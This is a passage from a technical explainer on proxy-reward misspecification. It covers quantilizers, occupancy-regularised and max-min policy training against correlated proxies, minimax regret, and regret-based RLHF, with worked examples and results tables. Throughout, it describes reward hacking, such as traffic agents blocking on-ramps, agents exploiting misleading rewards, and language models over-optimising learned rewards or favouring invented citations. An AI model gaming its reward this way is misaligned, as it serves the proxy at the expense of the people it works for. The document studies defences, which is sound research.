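Freezing attributes can leave the system no room to improve anything. In the recommendation example with starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, freezing diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of budget. Revenue and quality are then already as high as they can go, so the total stays at 16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

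Their other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy regularly. This offers no guarantee if the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a named one, and the maximin choice is then to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, so it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a named one. The person then names the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. Small enough changes must then raise utility, and the person can choose again before the robot goes too far.

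Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if U is concave, C is convex and the compactness condition holds. In each round, the person names the attributes that add the most and the least utility per unit of resource, and the robot keeps all the others fixed. In the recommendation example, the person might first name revenue and diversity, which move from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5. In the second round, the person names quality and well-being, which change in the same way. The total rises from 16 to 18 and then to the maximum of 20.

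Neth points out that this requires the person to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to true utility, and people use proxies because they cannot do that. A less demanding version is to stop the AI system whenever things seem to be getting worse. But the harm may appear late or have another cause, and the system has to let people switch it off. These are serious problems, though a designer can often make occasional checks of things that no sensor can measure at every step. For example, someone could walk the robot's routes once a week and notice tracks in the concrete.

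### A catch-all feature

The designer could also add one feature to stand for everything they failed to list, such as how closely the street resembles what it would have been without the robot. They don't know how much this feature matters, so they give its weight a range.

That range determines how many deliveries the robot gives up. Suppose leaving the street undisturbed replaces gentleness on the two-attribute curved frontier. If its weight is between 0 and 1, the robot still makes 9.10 units of deliveries. If the designer allows for disasters by widening the range to between 0 and 10, deliveries fall to 4.25 and the largest regret rises from 0.90 to 5.75. The robot then spends most of its effort leaving things alone, even if nothing on the street is fragile.

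The catch-all feature also has to respond to the harm. If it compares camera images, a passing shadow may count for more than a tyre mark in concrete. A catch-all changes an omitted harm from unrepresented to unweighted only if the measure detects that harm.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyses a more complete catch-all, in which the agent's true performance is the written reward U plus an unknown function I that can depend on the agent's action in any way. This covers every possible omission, but without a limit on I, no strategy can guarantee good performance. Carey gets this limit from demonstrations. A good teacher may leave something out of the written reward but will still behave well, so the average of I over the teacher's actions cannot be lower than −k, where k is a small loss.

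### Quantilizers

Demonstrations give the agent a reference policy, and staying close to that policy can limit the harm from omissions. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed the quantilizer as a way to do this. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it copies the reference distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an optimiser restricted to actions possible under that distribution.

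The guarantee follows from one inequality. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the reference, the quantilizer picks a with probability of at most D(a)/q. If omissions can only do harm, its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference, whatever the harm consists of. Its expected true performance is at least

E[U under the quantilizer] − k/q

Suppose human couriers drive over wet concrete on one trip in 1,000, doing 100 points of damage each time, and the written reward ignores this damage. The average damage per trip, k, is then 0.1 points. Crossing the concrete saves time, so in the worst case all of those trips are among the highest-scoring.

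| Trips the robot picks from | Average written reward | Chance of crossing the slab, at most | Average true value, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trips | 7 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| Top 10% | 9 | 1% | 8 |
| Top 1% | 9.5 | 10% | −0.5 |
| Top 0.1% | 10 | 100% | −90 |

Carey restates Taylor's proof that, under these assumptions, no strategy has a better guarantee than moderate optimisation. A strategy that takes some action c times as often as the reference does could cause c times the expected harm, because all the harm might come from that action. An action that the reference never takes could do unlimited harm.

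A quantilizer is therefore also a robust method. It maximises the lowest possible value over a set of rewards, but the reference's behaviour limits the set, so nobody has to list the features that I might depend on.

The guarantee weakens if the things left out can also be beneficial. The couriers' average could then look acceptable because a few very beneficial trips offset many harmful ones, and the quantilizer might keep only the harmful trips. Carey proves that if I has no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

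The reference also has to be acceptable in the present situation. If the couriers recorded their trips before the builder poured the concrete, a route that was common and harmless then may now cross it. The robot has to compare actual routes, because if it records a trip only as "40 metres of pavement", it can match the couriers' statistics and still drive over a slab that they avoided.

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% at each of three successive decisions can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

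Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a car was meant to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right, so the optimiser parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged hopper earned reward for leaning forward, and the optimiser leaned until it fell over. The third was a pinball game where the designer objected to trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers trained on human play beat the optimisers in all three tasks, but they clearly improved on plain imitation only in the hopper task, and only when they learned from the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task covered by the theoretical guarantee. The agents learned from a limited number of recorded games, which introduces errors that the theory doesn't account for.

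### Weaker incentives

Economists have studied a similar problem in people's pay. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on how rewarding what is measurable can lead agents away from what the employer wants. In that paper, a worker has several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure. A bonus for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others. The best bonus can be zero if the tasks compete for the same effort, an unmeasured task is essential, and the worker will put in reasonable effort without a bonus.

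For instance, a courier may be willing to work a ten-hour day for a fixed wage and not mind how she divides her time. She will spend half the day on careful handling if her employer asks. But even a small bonus per parcel gives her a reason to spend all ten hours on deliveries. However, a fixed wage gives her no reason to work harder than she would anyway.

This does not carry over directly to a reinforcement-learning agent. Multiplying its whole reward by 0.1 leaves its best response unchanged, because the agent has no other motive to weigh against the reward. Weakening the reward can change the best response if there is also a separate penalty for departing from a reference policy.

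Suppose the reference robot produces 5 units each of delivery, gentleness and protection for the ground. A new robot maximises β times the written reward (s₁ + 0.455·s₂) minus half the squared distance between its three totals and the reference robot's. The original budget of 100 applies, and each attribute is truly worth 1.

| β | Deliveries s₁ | Gentleness s₂ | Ground s₃ | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
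| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 6.71 | 5.66 | 4.79 | 17.2 |
| 10 | 8.12 | 5.17 | 2.71 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 9.00 | 4.33 | 0.43 | 13.8 |
| No penalty | 9.10 | 4.14 | 0 | 13.2 |

With β = 2, the robot comes close to the best achievable utility of 17.3, even though the written reward gives the ground no value. The reference left part of the budget unused, so the robot first improves by using that part. Stronger incentives make it take resources from the ground.

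The designer still has to choose β without seeing the last column, because calculating it requires the missing attribute. The penalty must also depend on how the robot treats the ground, even though no reward assigns a value to changes in that treatment. The penalty can only preserve what the reference robot already does. If the reference robot had given the ground no protection, s₃ would stay at zero for every β.

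## Training against the worst reward that correlates with the proxy

The penalty in that example needs a total that measures how the robot treats the ground. A designer who forgot about the ground could compare the two robots' full occupancy measures instead. Driving over wet concrete more often than the reference robot then counts as a departure, even if no reward function has a term for concrete. The designer still has to decide how heavily to penalise departures. Recent work derives this weight from how closely the proxy reward tracks the true reward on familiar behaviour.

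### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want across the behaviour they have in mind. In one of their tests, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. But cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

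A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if

r = E_ref[z(proxy) · z(true)]

Here E_ref is the average over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits, and z rescales a reward to have mean zero and standard deviation one over those visits. Occupancies in this section sum to one, so a policy's value is its average reward per visit. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy.

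Let p be the rise in proxy value over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the rise in true value, also in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) · [p − √(1 − r²) · √χ²]

χ² = Σ m(s, a)² / m_ref(s, a) − 1

The chi-squared divergence χ² between the new policy and the reference policy is zero if they have the same occupancy measure, and infinite if the new policy does something the reference policy never does. Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) maximises this bound, with a heavier penalty on divergence when the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is weaker.

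Language-model developers usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' choices of action instead. This penalty can miss small changes that add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. KL divergence also grows more slowly than χ² divergence. If a policy does something 100 times as often as the reference policy, each occurrence counts for about 4.6 in KL divergence and 99 in χ² divergence.

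The next table gives median true returns over five runs. For each penalty, it uses the strength that gave the best result.

| Test | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
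| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five tests, and the χ² penalty prevented it in all five. However, choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a designer would not have. Staying close to the reference policy can also limit improvement. In Pandemic, ORPO achieved only about 11% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward.

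### The worst reward in the set

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the same assumption into a reward set. The set contains every function of states and actions that has correlation r with the proxy, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, so nobody has to list features. Fixing the mean and standard deviation gives the candidate rewards a common zero point and unit. The agent then looks for the maximin policy over this set.

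The difficulty is that a policy's value depends on its own visits, while the set's limits depend on the reference policy's visits. A change of measure puts both on the same footing. With L(s, a) = m(s, a) / m_ref(s, a), the value of the new policy is

E_ref[L · R]

Let P be the proxy after the same rescaling, so that p is its average under the new policy. Every reward in the set has the form

R = r · P + √(1 − r²) · U

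where U has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with P under the reference policy. The adversary can choose only U. The ratio L splits in a similar way:

L = 1 + p · P + D

D is the part of the change in behaviour that the proxy does not account for. The most damaging U points in exactly the opposite direction to D, so the adversary lowers the reward where the policy goes more often than its pursuit of the proxy explains. The size of D is √(χ² − p²), which gives the worst-case value:

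r · p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

Liu and colleagues derive this formula with Lagrange multipliers and use a similar decomposition to prove that the adversary's choice is the worst possible.

For example, suppose human couriers take steps on two shortcuts and on the pavement, and the proxy gives 1 for each step on a shortcut and −1 for each step on the pavement. Two robots, X and Y, both use the shortcuts more than the couriers do.

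| Kind of step | Couriers | Robot X | Robot Y | Proxy | Worst reward for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 50% | 20% | 20% | −1 | −0.60 |
| Dry shortcut | 40% | 64% | 40% | 1 | 1.17 |
| Shortcut over wet concrete | 10% | 16% | 40% | 1 | −1.66 |

Both robots have a proxy value of 0.6, and in this example r is also 0.6. Robot X keeps the couriers' ratio of dry to wet shortcuts, so its χ² is 0.36. This equals p², so the penalty is zero and every reward in the set gives Robot X a value of 0.36. Robot Y has a χ² of 1.08, so its worst-case value is 0.36 − 0.68 = −0.32. The reward that produces this value penalises wet concrete, although nobody named concrete as a concern.

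The ORPO bound penalizes robot X for all of its departure from the couriers' behavior, including the part that the proxy explains, and guarantees it a gain of only 0.2.

### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 1 in Liu and colleagues' paper states that the true improvement over the reference policy is at least the worst-case value above. The theorem assumes that the true reward is in the set and that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does. If the couriers had never crossed wet concrete, the adversary could assign crossing it an arbitrarily low reward without affecting the correlation, so a single crossing would have an unlimited worst-case loss.

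In principle, this makes the agent avoid everything unfamiliar. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that their bound can fail to certify improvements that use only familiar actions. For any r between 0 and 1, they construct a problem where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound.

The set covers many omissions that a list of features would miss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that optimisation drives an omitted attribute to its minimum does not apply, because some candidate rewards penalise damage to that attribute. This works only if the state description registers the damage. If the robot's cameras cannot tell the two shortcuts apart, robots X and Y have the same occupancy measure, and the planner guarantees both a gain of 0.36. Robot Y's true value could still be −0.32, because the omission is again unrepresented and the theorem does not cover it.

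### Restricting the set to known features

Such a large set may contain implausible rewards and make the agent too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore also propose a linear variant, in which every reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights, subject to the same limits on correlation, mean and standard deviation. The adversary chooses these few weights by solving a small quadratic programme, and the agent trains on the resulting reward. The two steps alternate as the policy changes.

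Designers can read the adversary's weights to see where a policy is vulnerable. In Traffic, the worst reward for the max-min policy put nearly all its weight on headway, the distance between vehicles, while the worst reward for ORPO weighted speed and headway about equally. But the variant also restores the old weakness, because its set excludes any reward that depends on a feature outside the list.

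### Results in five tests

Liu and colleagues used the same five settings, each with a flawed proxy:

- In Traffic, the proxy rewards speed where the true reward counts commuting time.
- In Pandemic, a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out political cost.
- In Glucose, the proxy measures the cost of treatment and the true reward measures the patient's health risk.
- In Tomato, a robot waters plants, and the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
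- In the language-model test, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

The proxy and true returns below are in the original units. The worst-case returns are in standard deviations of reward under the reference policy.

| Test | Policy | Proxy return | True return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Reference | 1,474 | −1,004 | 0 |
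| | ORPO | 1,543 | −666 | −19,600 |
| | Max-min | 1,547 | −750 | −268 |
| | Linear max-min | 1,522 | −675 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | Reference | −12.01 | −12.01 | 0 |
| | ORPO | −10.61 | −12.84 | −5,310,000 |
| | Max-min | −11.01 | −11.01 | −63 |
| | Linear max-min | −5.93 | −9.90 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | Reference | −118 | −79,700 | 0 |
| | ORPO | −68 | −49,700 | −27.5 |
| | Max-min | −66 | −48,200 | −1.7 |
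| Tomato | Reference | 6.37 | 5.96 | 0 |
| | ORPO | 9.10 | 9.10 | −1.51 |
| | Max-min | 8.24 | 8.24 | −1.37 |
| Language model | Reference | −0.29 | 15.97 | 0 |
| | ORPO | −0.23 | 16.51 | −1.84 |
| | Max-min | −0.21 | 16.32 | −0.10 |

Max-min training reduced the worst-case loss in every test, often by a very large amount. ORPO did better on the true reward in Traffic, Tomato and the language-model test, while max-min did better in Pandemic and slightly better in Glucose. An average of five small reward models, another common defence, scored 16.12 in the language-model test.

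The reference policy scores 0 in the worst case because every reward in the set has mean 0 under it. All the trained policies scored below 0, so Theorem 1 does not guarantee that any of them improves on the reference policy. Keeping the reference policy would have been the better maximin choice, so the algorithm did not find the maximin policy, even though training in Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose began from a copy of the reference policy. The evidence that most of the trained policies are improvements comes from the true returns, which a designer could not have seen.

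The worst-case figures also leave out visits to state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited. In Tomato, an ORPO policy with more accurate visit ratios scored −1.09, better than max-min, but it made these visits about three times as often, though still only about 3 times in 100,000. Counting them would make max-min the better policy only if each one could lower the reward by more than about 13,500 standard deviations.

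### The missing political cost

Pandemic is the clearest test of an omission in the proxy, because its true reward is the proxy plus a term for political cost. Subtracting the proxy return from the true return shows how much political cost each policy incurred. The reference policy incurred none. ORPO raised the proxy return by 1.40 but incurred 2.23 points of political cost, so its true return fell below the reference policy's. This is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The result may depend on tuning, since ORPO improved the true return in their experiments.

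Max-min gained 1.00 on the proxy and caused no political harm. As hoped, it avoided the forgotten harm by avoiding unfamiliar behaviour.

Linear max-min had the best true return because it gained 6.08 points on the proxy, although it also incurred 3.97 points of political cost, the most of any policy. If political cost had mattered about 1.5 times as much, this policy would have done worse than the reference policy. Its success here depended partly on the size of the missing weight, which the designer would not have known.

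Another test evaluated each policy twice under its worst-case linear reward. In the first evaluation, the adversary could put weight only on the proxy's features. In the second, it could put weight on the true reward's features, some of which were absent from training.

| Test | Policy | Worst case with proxy's features | Worst case with true reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 |
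| | Max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| | Linear max-min | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic | ORPO | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| | Max-min | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| | Linear max-min | 0.65 | −0.17 |

Only the linear variant beat the reference policy in the worst case, and it lost that advantage once the adversary could use an unfamiliar feature. The general method's worst-case result stayed the same to two decimal places. In Pandemic, this is because its policy incurs no political cost, so putting a weight on that cost makes no difference. The linear policy's worst case in Pandemic was still better, at −0.17 compared with −1.11 for the general method.

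However, that −0.17 may be too optimistic. If the reference policy never incurs political cost, the correlation does not constrain how much that cost matters, so the adversary should be able to put unlimited weight on it.

### Choosing the correlation

The designer has to supply r, and the results depend heavily on it. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies with r ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

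| Test | Values of r that beat the reference policy | True return of the reference policy | Lowest true return at other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 to 0.4 | −1,004 | −1,428 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 to 0.9 | −12.01 | −19.27 |
| Glucose | 0.7 to 0.9 | −79,700 | −169,300 |
| Tomato | 0.2 to 0.6 | 5.96 | 0.13 |

They attribute the poor results at low r to excessive caution. But an overcautious agent should stay close to the reference policy, not do far worse than it, so failures of optimisation or estimation seem a more likely explanation. In Traffic, ORPO beat the reference policy at seven of the nine corresponding settings, compared with two for max-min.

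Liu and colleagues say that for the main tests they picked the r with the best worst-case return, a rule that does not require knowing the true reward. Their choices fell inside the successful range in all four tests, although in Tomato r = 0.2 had a better worst-case return than the 0.4 they used. The rule also compares returns over different reward sets, and a higher r usually gives the adversary a narrower set to choose from, so the same policy can look safer at a higher r.

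A designer could instead estimate r by judging a sample of the reference policy's actions. With 50 independent judgements and an estimate of 0.7, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.82. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end for extra caution, but in Pandemic a value near 0.5 led to a policy worse than the reference.

Sampling also cannot reveal a harm that the reference policy never causes. If the couriers never cross wet concrete, a proxy that omits damage to it can have a measured correlation of 1. The penalty on familiar behaviour then disappears, and only the ban on unfamiliar behaviour protects the concrete.

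### Estimating how often a policy visits a state

The algorithm needs the ratio L to enforce that ban, but it can compute L directly only in small problems. In larger ones, it trains a discriminator, a neural network that learns to distinguish the two policies' visits, and calculates L from the network's output.

In the original ORPO code for Traffic, the discriminator's loss stayed at about 1.4, the same as guessing with equal odds. Liu and colleagues trained it for longer and brought the loss below 0.2. The extra training raised the total training time from about 5 hours to 10 in Traffic and from 7 hours to 37 in Glucose. It also roughly halved ORPO's unfamiliar visits in Traffic.

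In Pandemic and Glucose, longer training helped little, and the discriminator flagged no unfamiliar visits by any policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the discriminator may have missed rare events. Their error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it can take 16 times as much data. The bound also assumes that the ratios have a known upper limit, which rules out behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The estimate is therefore least reliable for such behaviour, where protection against omissions most depends on it.

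### Regret over the correlation

Max-min training measures value relative to the reference policy, not relative to the best policy for each reward. Liu and colleagues propose a form of regret as future work. Let J_r(π) be the worst-case value of policy π when the correlation is r. The agent would then solve

min_π max_r [max_π′ J_r(π′) − J_r(π)]

This would protect a designer who is unsure of r. It is still maximin at each level of correlation, so it differs from minimax regret over the rewards themselves.

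### Minimax regret over training environments

For ways to train such a policy, Liu and colleagues point to work that uses minimax regret to choose training environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, like the agent that ran to the right instead of seeking the coin. In the paper's example, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes and each piece is worth 1 point, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, a loss so small that ordinary training may never correct it.

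Their method adds an adversary that picks the mazes where the mouse has the most regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese then meets more and more mazes with cheese outside the corner. They prove that if a policy's largest expected regret is within ε of the minimum, its expected value is within ε of optimal on any mix of the available mazes. This guarantee holds because the mouse can see where the cheese is, so a single policy can have zero regret in every maze. When a designer is unsure of a weight in the reward, there is usually no single policy with zero regret for every possible weight.

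Maximin lacks this guarantee. If the cheese is walled off in some mazes, every policy scores 0 there, so maximin gives the mouse no reason to look for cheese in the other mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. Training on a fixed mix of mazes taught the right goal only when at least about 10% of them separated the two goals, or about 1% in the easiest world. The strongest adversary, which could edit mazes and was given the exact regret, taught the right goal even when such mazes made up one in 100,000 of the original mix. When it had to estimate regret from the best score so far, it did worse than the fixed mix in the most complex world, where a mouse had to collect keys and open chests. High scores were rare in the mazes that separated the goals, so the estimates were much too low.

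They also assume that the reward is reliable in the mazes that separate the two goals. If a delivery robot's reward ignores wet concrete, the robot has zero regret for crossing it, so the adversary has no reason to choose streets with wet concrete.

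## Worst-case value and worst-case regret in language-model training

Developers of language models often learn the reward from people's choices, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model whose scores predict which response people will prefer, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The reward model has learned from a limited number of comparisons, and training pushes the language model towards responses unlike the ones people compared. In a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, the learned reward kept rising as training continued, but the score from a stronger "gold" reward model, which stood in for people, rose at first and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

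In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) treat the learned reward as uncertain and train to minimize worst-case regret. They compare this with maximin training, which maximizes worst-case value.

### A set of rewards around the learned one

Take a single prompt and imagine a list of every possible response. Let r̂_i be the learned reward of response i, s_i its true reward and π_i the probability that the model gives it. The reward set contains every s whose total distance from the learned reward is at most δ:

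|s₁ − r̂₁| + … + |s_n − r̂_n| ≤ δ

Wang and colleagues start from a more general description, in which users value the same response differently and the set contains distributions of rewards. They compare distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one into the other. A policy's expected value depends only on the average reward across users, so the set reduces to the one above. If the model could choose its responses to each prompt independently, the training problem would also split into a separate problem for each prompt. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can only approximate those separate solutions.

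Worst-case regret is usually hard to compute, but here the adversary has a simple best move, which is to add the entire budget δ to the reward of one response. The largest regret of a policy is therefore

max_i [ r̂_i − π · r̂ + δ(1 − π_i) ]

The first two terms give the policy's shortfall from response i under the learned reward. Raising the reward of response i by δ adds δ to the value of always giving that response, but only δπ_i to the policy's value, so the shortfall grows by δ(1 − π_i).

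An adversary that attacks value does the most damage by lowering the reward of the policy's most likely response. The lowest value is

π · r̂ − δ · max_i π_i

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2.

| Probabilities of the three responses | Value under learned reward | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
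| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.67 | 1 | 2.67 |

The regret rule picks the probabilities (0.75, 0.25, 0). The adversary can then cause a regret of 0.75 by raising the first response's score to 5, raising the second's to 4, or lowering the first's to 1. Because it accounts for the last case, the rule also guards against a top score that is too high. The worst-case-value rule picks (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its largest regret is twice that of the regret rule and higher than that of always giving the first response.

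### The water-filling solution

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule has a solution of the following form, where t is a threshold:

π_i = max(0, r̂_i − t) / δ for every response except the best

The best response receives the remaining probability. To find the threshold t, the planner starts at the top reward and lowers t until the amounts by which higher rewards exceed it add up to δ. In the example, t is 1.5, because 3 and 2 exceed it by 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2. The second response gets 0.5/2 = 0.25, the third gets nothing because its reward is below t, and the first gets 0.75. Engineers call this kind of solution water-filling because the threshold is like the surface of water settling over an uneven floor.

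The planner stops lowering t earlier if hedging would give up too much reward, meaning the rewards above the threshold fall short of the best reward by more than δ in total.

The two rules respond differently as δ grows:

| δ | Regret rule | Worst-case-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 4 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 8 | 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
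| 20 | 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

The worst-case-value rule gives equal probability to some number of top responses, regardless of their order, while the regret rule still gives more probability to responses with higher learned reward. Under extreme caution, both come close to choosing at random from the whole list, which for a language model would mean producing random strings of text. With the correlation-based reward sets of Liu and colleagues, an extremely cautious agent should instead return to its reference policy, which is a much better fallback.

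### From the solution to a training bonus

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues implement the solution by modifying an existing training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Wang and colleagues add a bonus of δ to the reward of the response with the highest r̂_i − δπ_i, which is a high-scoring response that the model rarely gives.

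In the example, suppose the model gives the first response 90% of the time and the second 10%. The values of r̂_i − δπ_i are then 1.2, 1.8 and 0, so the second response gets the bonus. Training uses rewards of 3, 4 and 0, which makes the second response more likely. If the probabilities are instead 60% and 40%, the first response gets the bonus and training makes it more likely. The bonus switches from one response to the other at 75% and 25%, which is the water-filling solution.

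A sampled group may not include the response that should get the bonus, so the main version of the algorithm divides the bonus among the sampled responses in proportion to exp((r̂_i − δπ_i)/τ). A lower temperature τ brings this closer to the exact rule but makes the estimate noisier. The approximation error is provably at most τ log n for n possible responses. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, responses of up to 128 tokens and the τ of 2 used in the main experiment, this bound is above 3,000 points, which is too loose to be useful in practice. The probability of any complete response is also tiny, so the algorithm rescales the probabilities within each group and adjusts δ to match. The exact theory motivates the final method but does not guarantee its performance.

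The budget δ can also grow during training. Let λ be any positive number and KL the current model's KL divergence from the initial one. Wang and colleagues show that the average error of the learned reward on the current model's responses is at most

(KL + constant) / λ

The constant depends on λ and on how wrong the reward model is about the initial model's responses, which nobody knows exactly. They therefore use the simple rule δ = δ₀ + α · KL, where the designer chooses δ₀ and α. Drift from the initial model increases the hedging between responses without directly lowering the model's reward, which a standard KL penalty would do.

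### Results with a small language model

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion parameters, on prompts from a public collection of conversations with an assistant. The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters, and a separate reward model supplied the gold score. The two reward models scored the same response higher in 85.7% of 5,000 test pairs. Each method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds.

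The table gives each method's highest average gold score during training and its proxy score at that point, both as improvements over the initial model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an older standard method that trains a second network to predict rewards.

| Method | Highest gold score | Proxy score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |
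| Worst-case regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case regret, shared bonus and growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| Average of five reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Average of five minus a variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |

The main regret method did best, and the worst-case-value method did worse than training with no protection. This fits the theory, in which worst-case value discards more of the information in the learned reward. But the most direct version of the regret rule, which gives the whole bonus to one response, scored below both PPO and GRPO. The advantage over ordinary training therefore depends on sharing the bonus among responses and choosing δ well.

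The experiments relied on the gold model more than a designer could expect to in practice. The researchers did not use it to update the language model, but they used it to label the 20,000 pairs for fine-tuning the proxy and to tune the method's settings. They tried more than 25 combinations of settings for the regret method but report one strength for the variance penalty. The table also shows each method at the point in training where its gold score was highest. A designer without that score would not know when to stop, and every method can get worse if training continues too long.

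The ensembles' five members were also smaller models than the single proxy, so the ensembles' low scores may reflect weaker members as well as the method of combining them.

No people judged the responses. The gold model learned from people's preferences, and the proxy learned from the gold model's labels. If those people overlooked something, both models could share the omission, and the test could not reveal it. The result is good evidence that regret can work better than worst-case value when a small model trains on an imperfect proxy. It is still unknown whether people would prefer the responses or whether the advantage holds for much larger models.

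### When the proxy ranks responses correctly

Wang and colleagues also prove that the regret rule achieves at least as much true value as the worst-case-value rule if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, even if it gets the sizes of their rewards wrong. They do this by showing that, for every k, the regret rule gives the top k responses at least as much total probability as the worst-case-value rule does. This holds because the worst-case-value rule spreads probability equally over the top m responses, while the regret rule covers at most m responses and gives higher-ranked ones at least as much as lower-ranked ones.

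For example, if the true rewards are 10, 1 and 0, the regret rule's policy from the earlier example is worth 7.75 and the worst-case-value rule's is worth 5.5, while always giving the first response is worth 10. When the ranking is correct, any hedging lowers the true value, so the theorem shows only that the regret rule loses less value by hedging than the worst-case-value rule does.

The comparison can reverse when the ranking is wrong. Suppose the first response contains an invented citation, and the people who compared responses never checked citations. The learned rewards are still 3, 2 and 0, but the true rewards are −5, 2 and 0.

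| Rule | True value if δ = 2 | True value if δ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest learned reward | −5 | −5 |
| Worst-case regret | −3.25 | −1.75 |
| Worst-case value | −1.5 | −1 |

The regret rule does worse here because it relies more on the proxy's ranking. With δ = 2, the true reward is outside the set, since the error in the first response's score is 8. With δ = 8, the set includes the true reward, but the regret rule still gives the invented citation half the time. The set allows for an error in any response's score but doesn't identify which score is wrong. A larger δ makes the bad response less common only by making the model less selective in general.

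The reward set assigns a separate score to every complete response, so it can represent this omission, unlike the wet concrete that the delivery robot could not recognise. But the designer would need to know roughly how large the error was to choose δ, and would then have to accept the drawbacks of caution on every prompt.

Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs and another that agreed on 95.2%. Over-optimisation was strongest with the weaker proxy, and the methods performed much more similarly with the stronger one. Agreement does not measure omissions that the two models share, so two models that both overrate invented citations will still agree.

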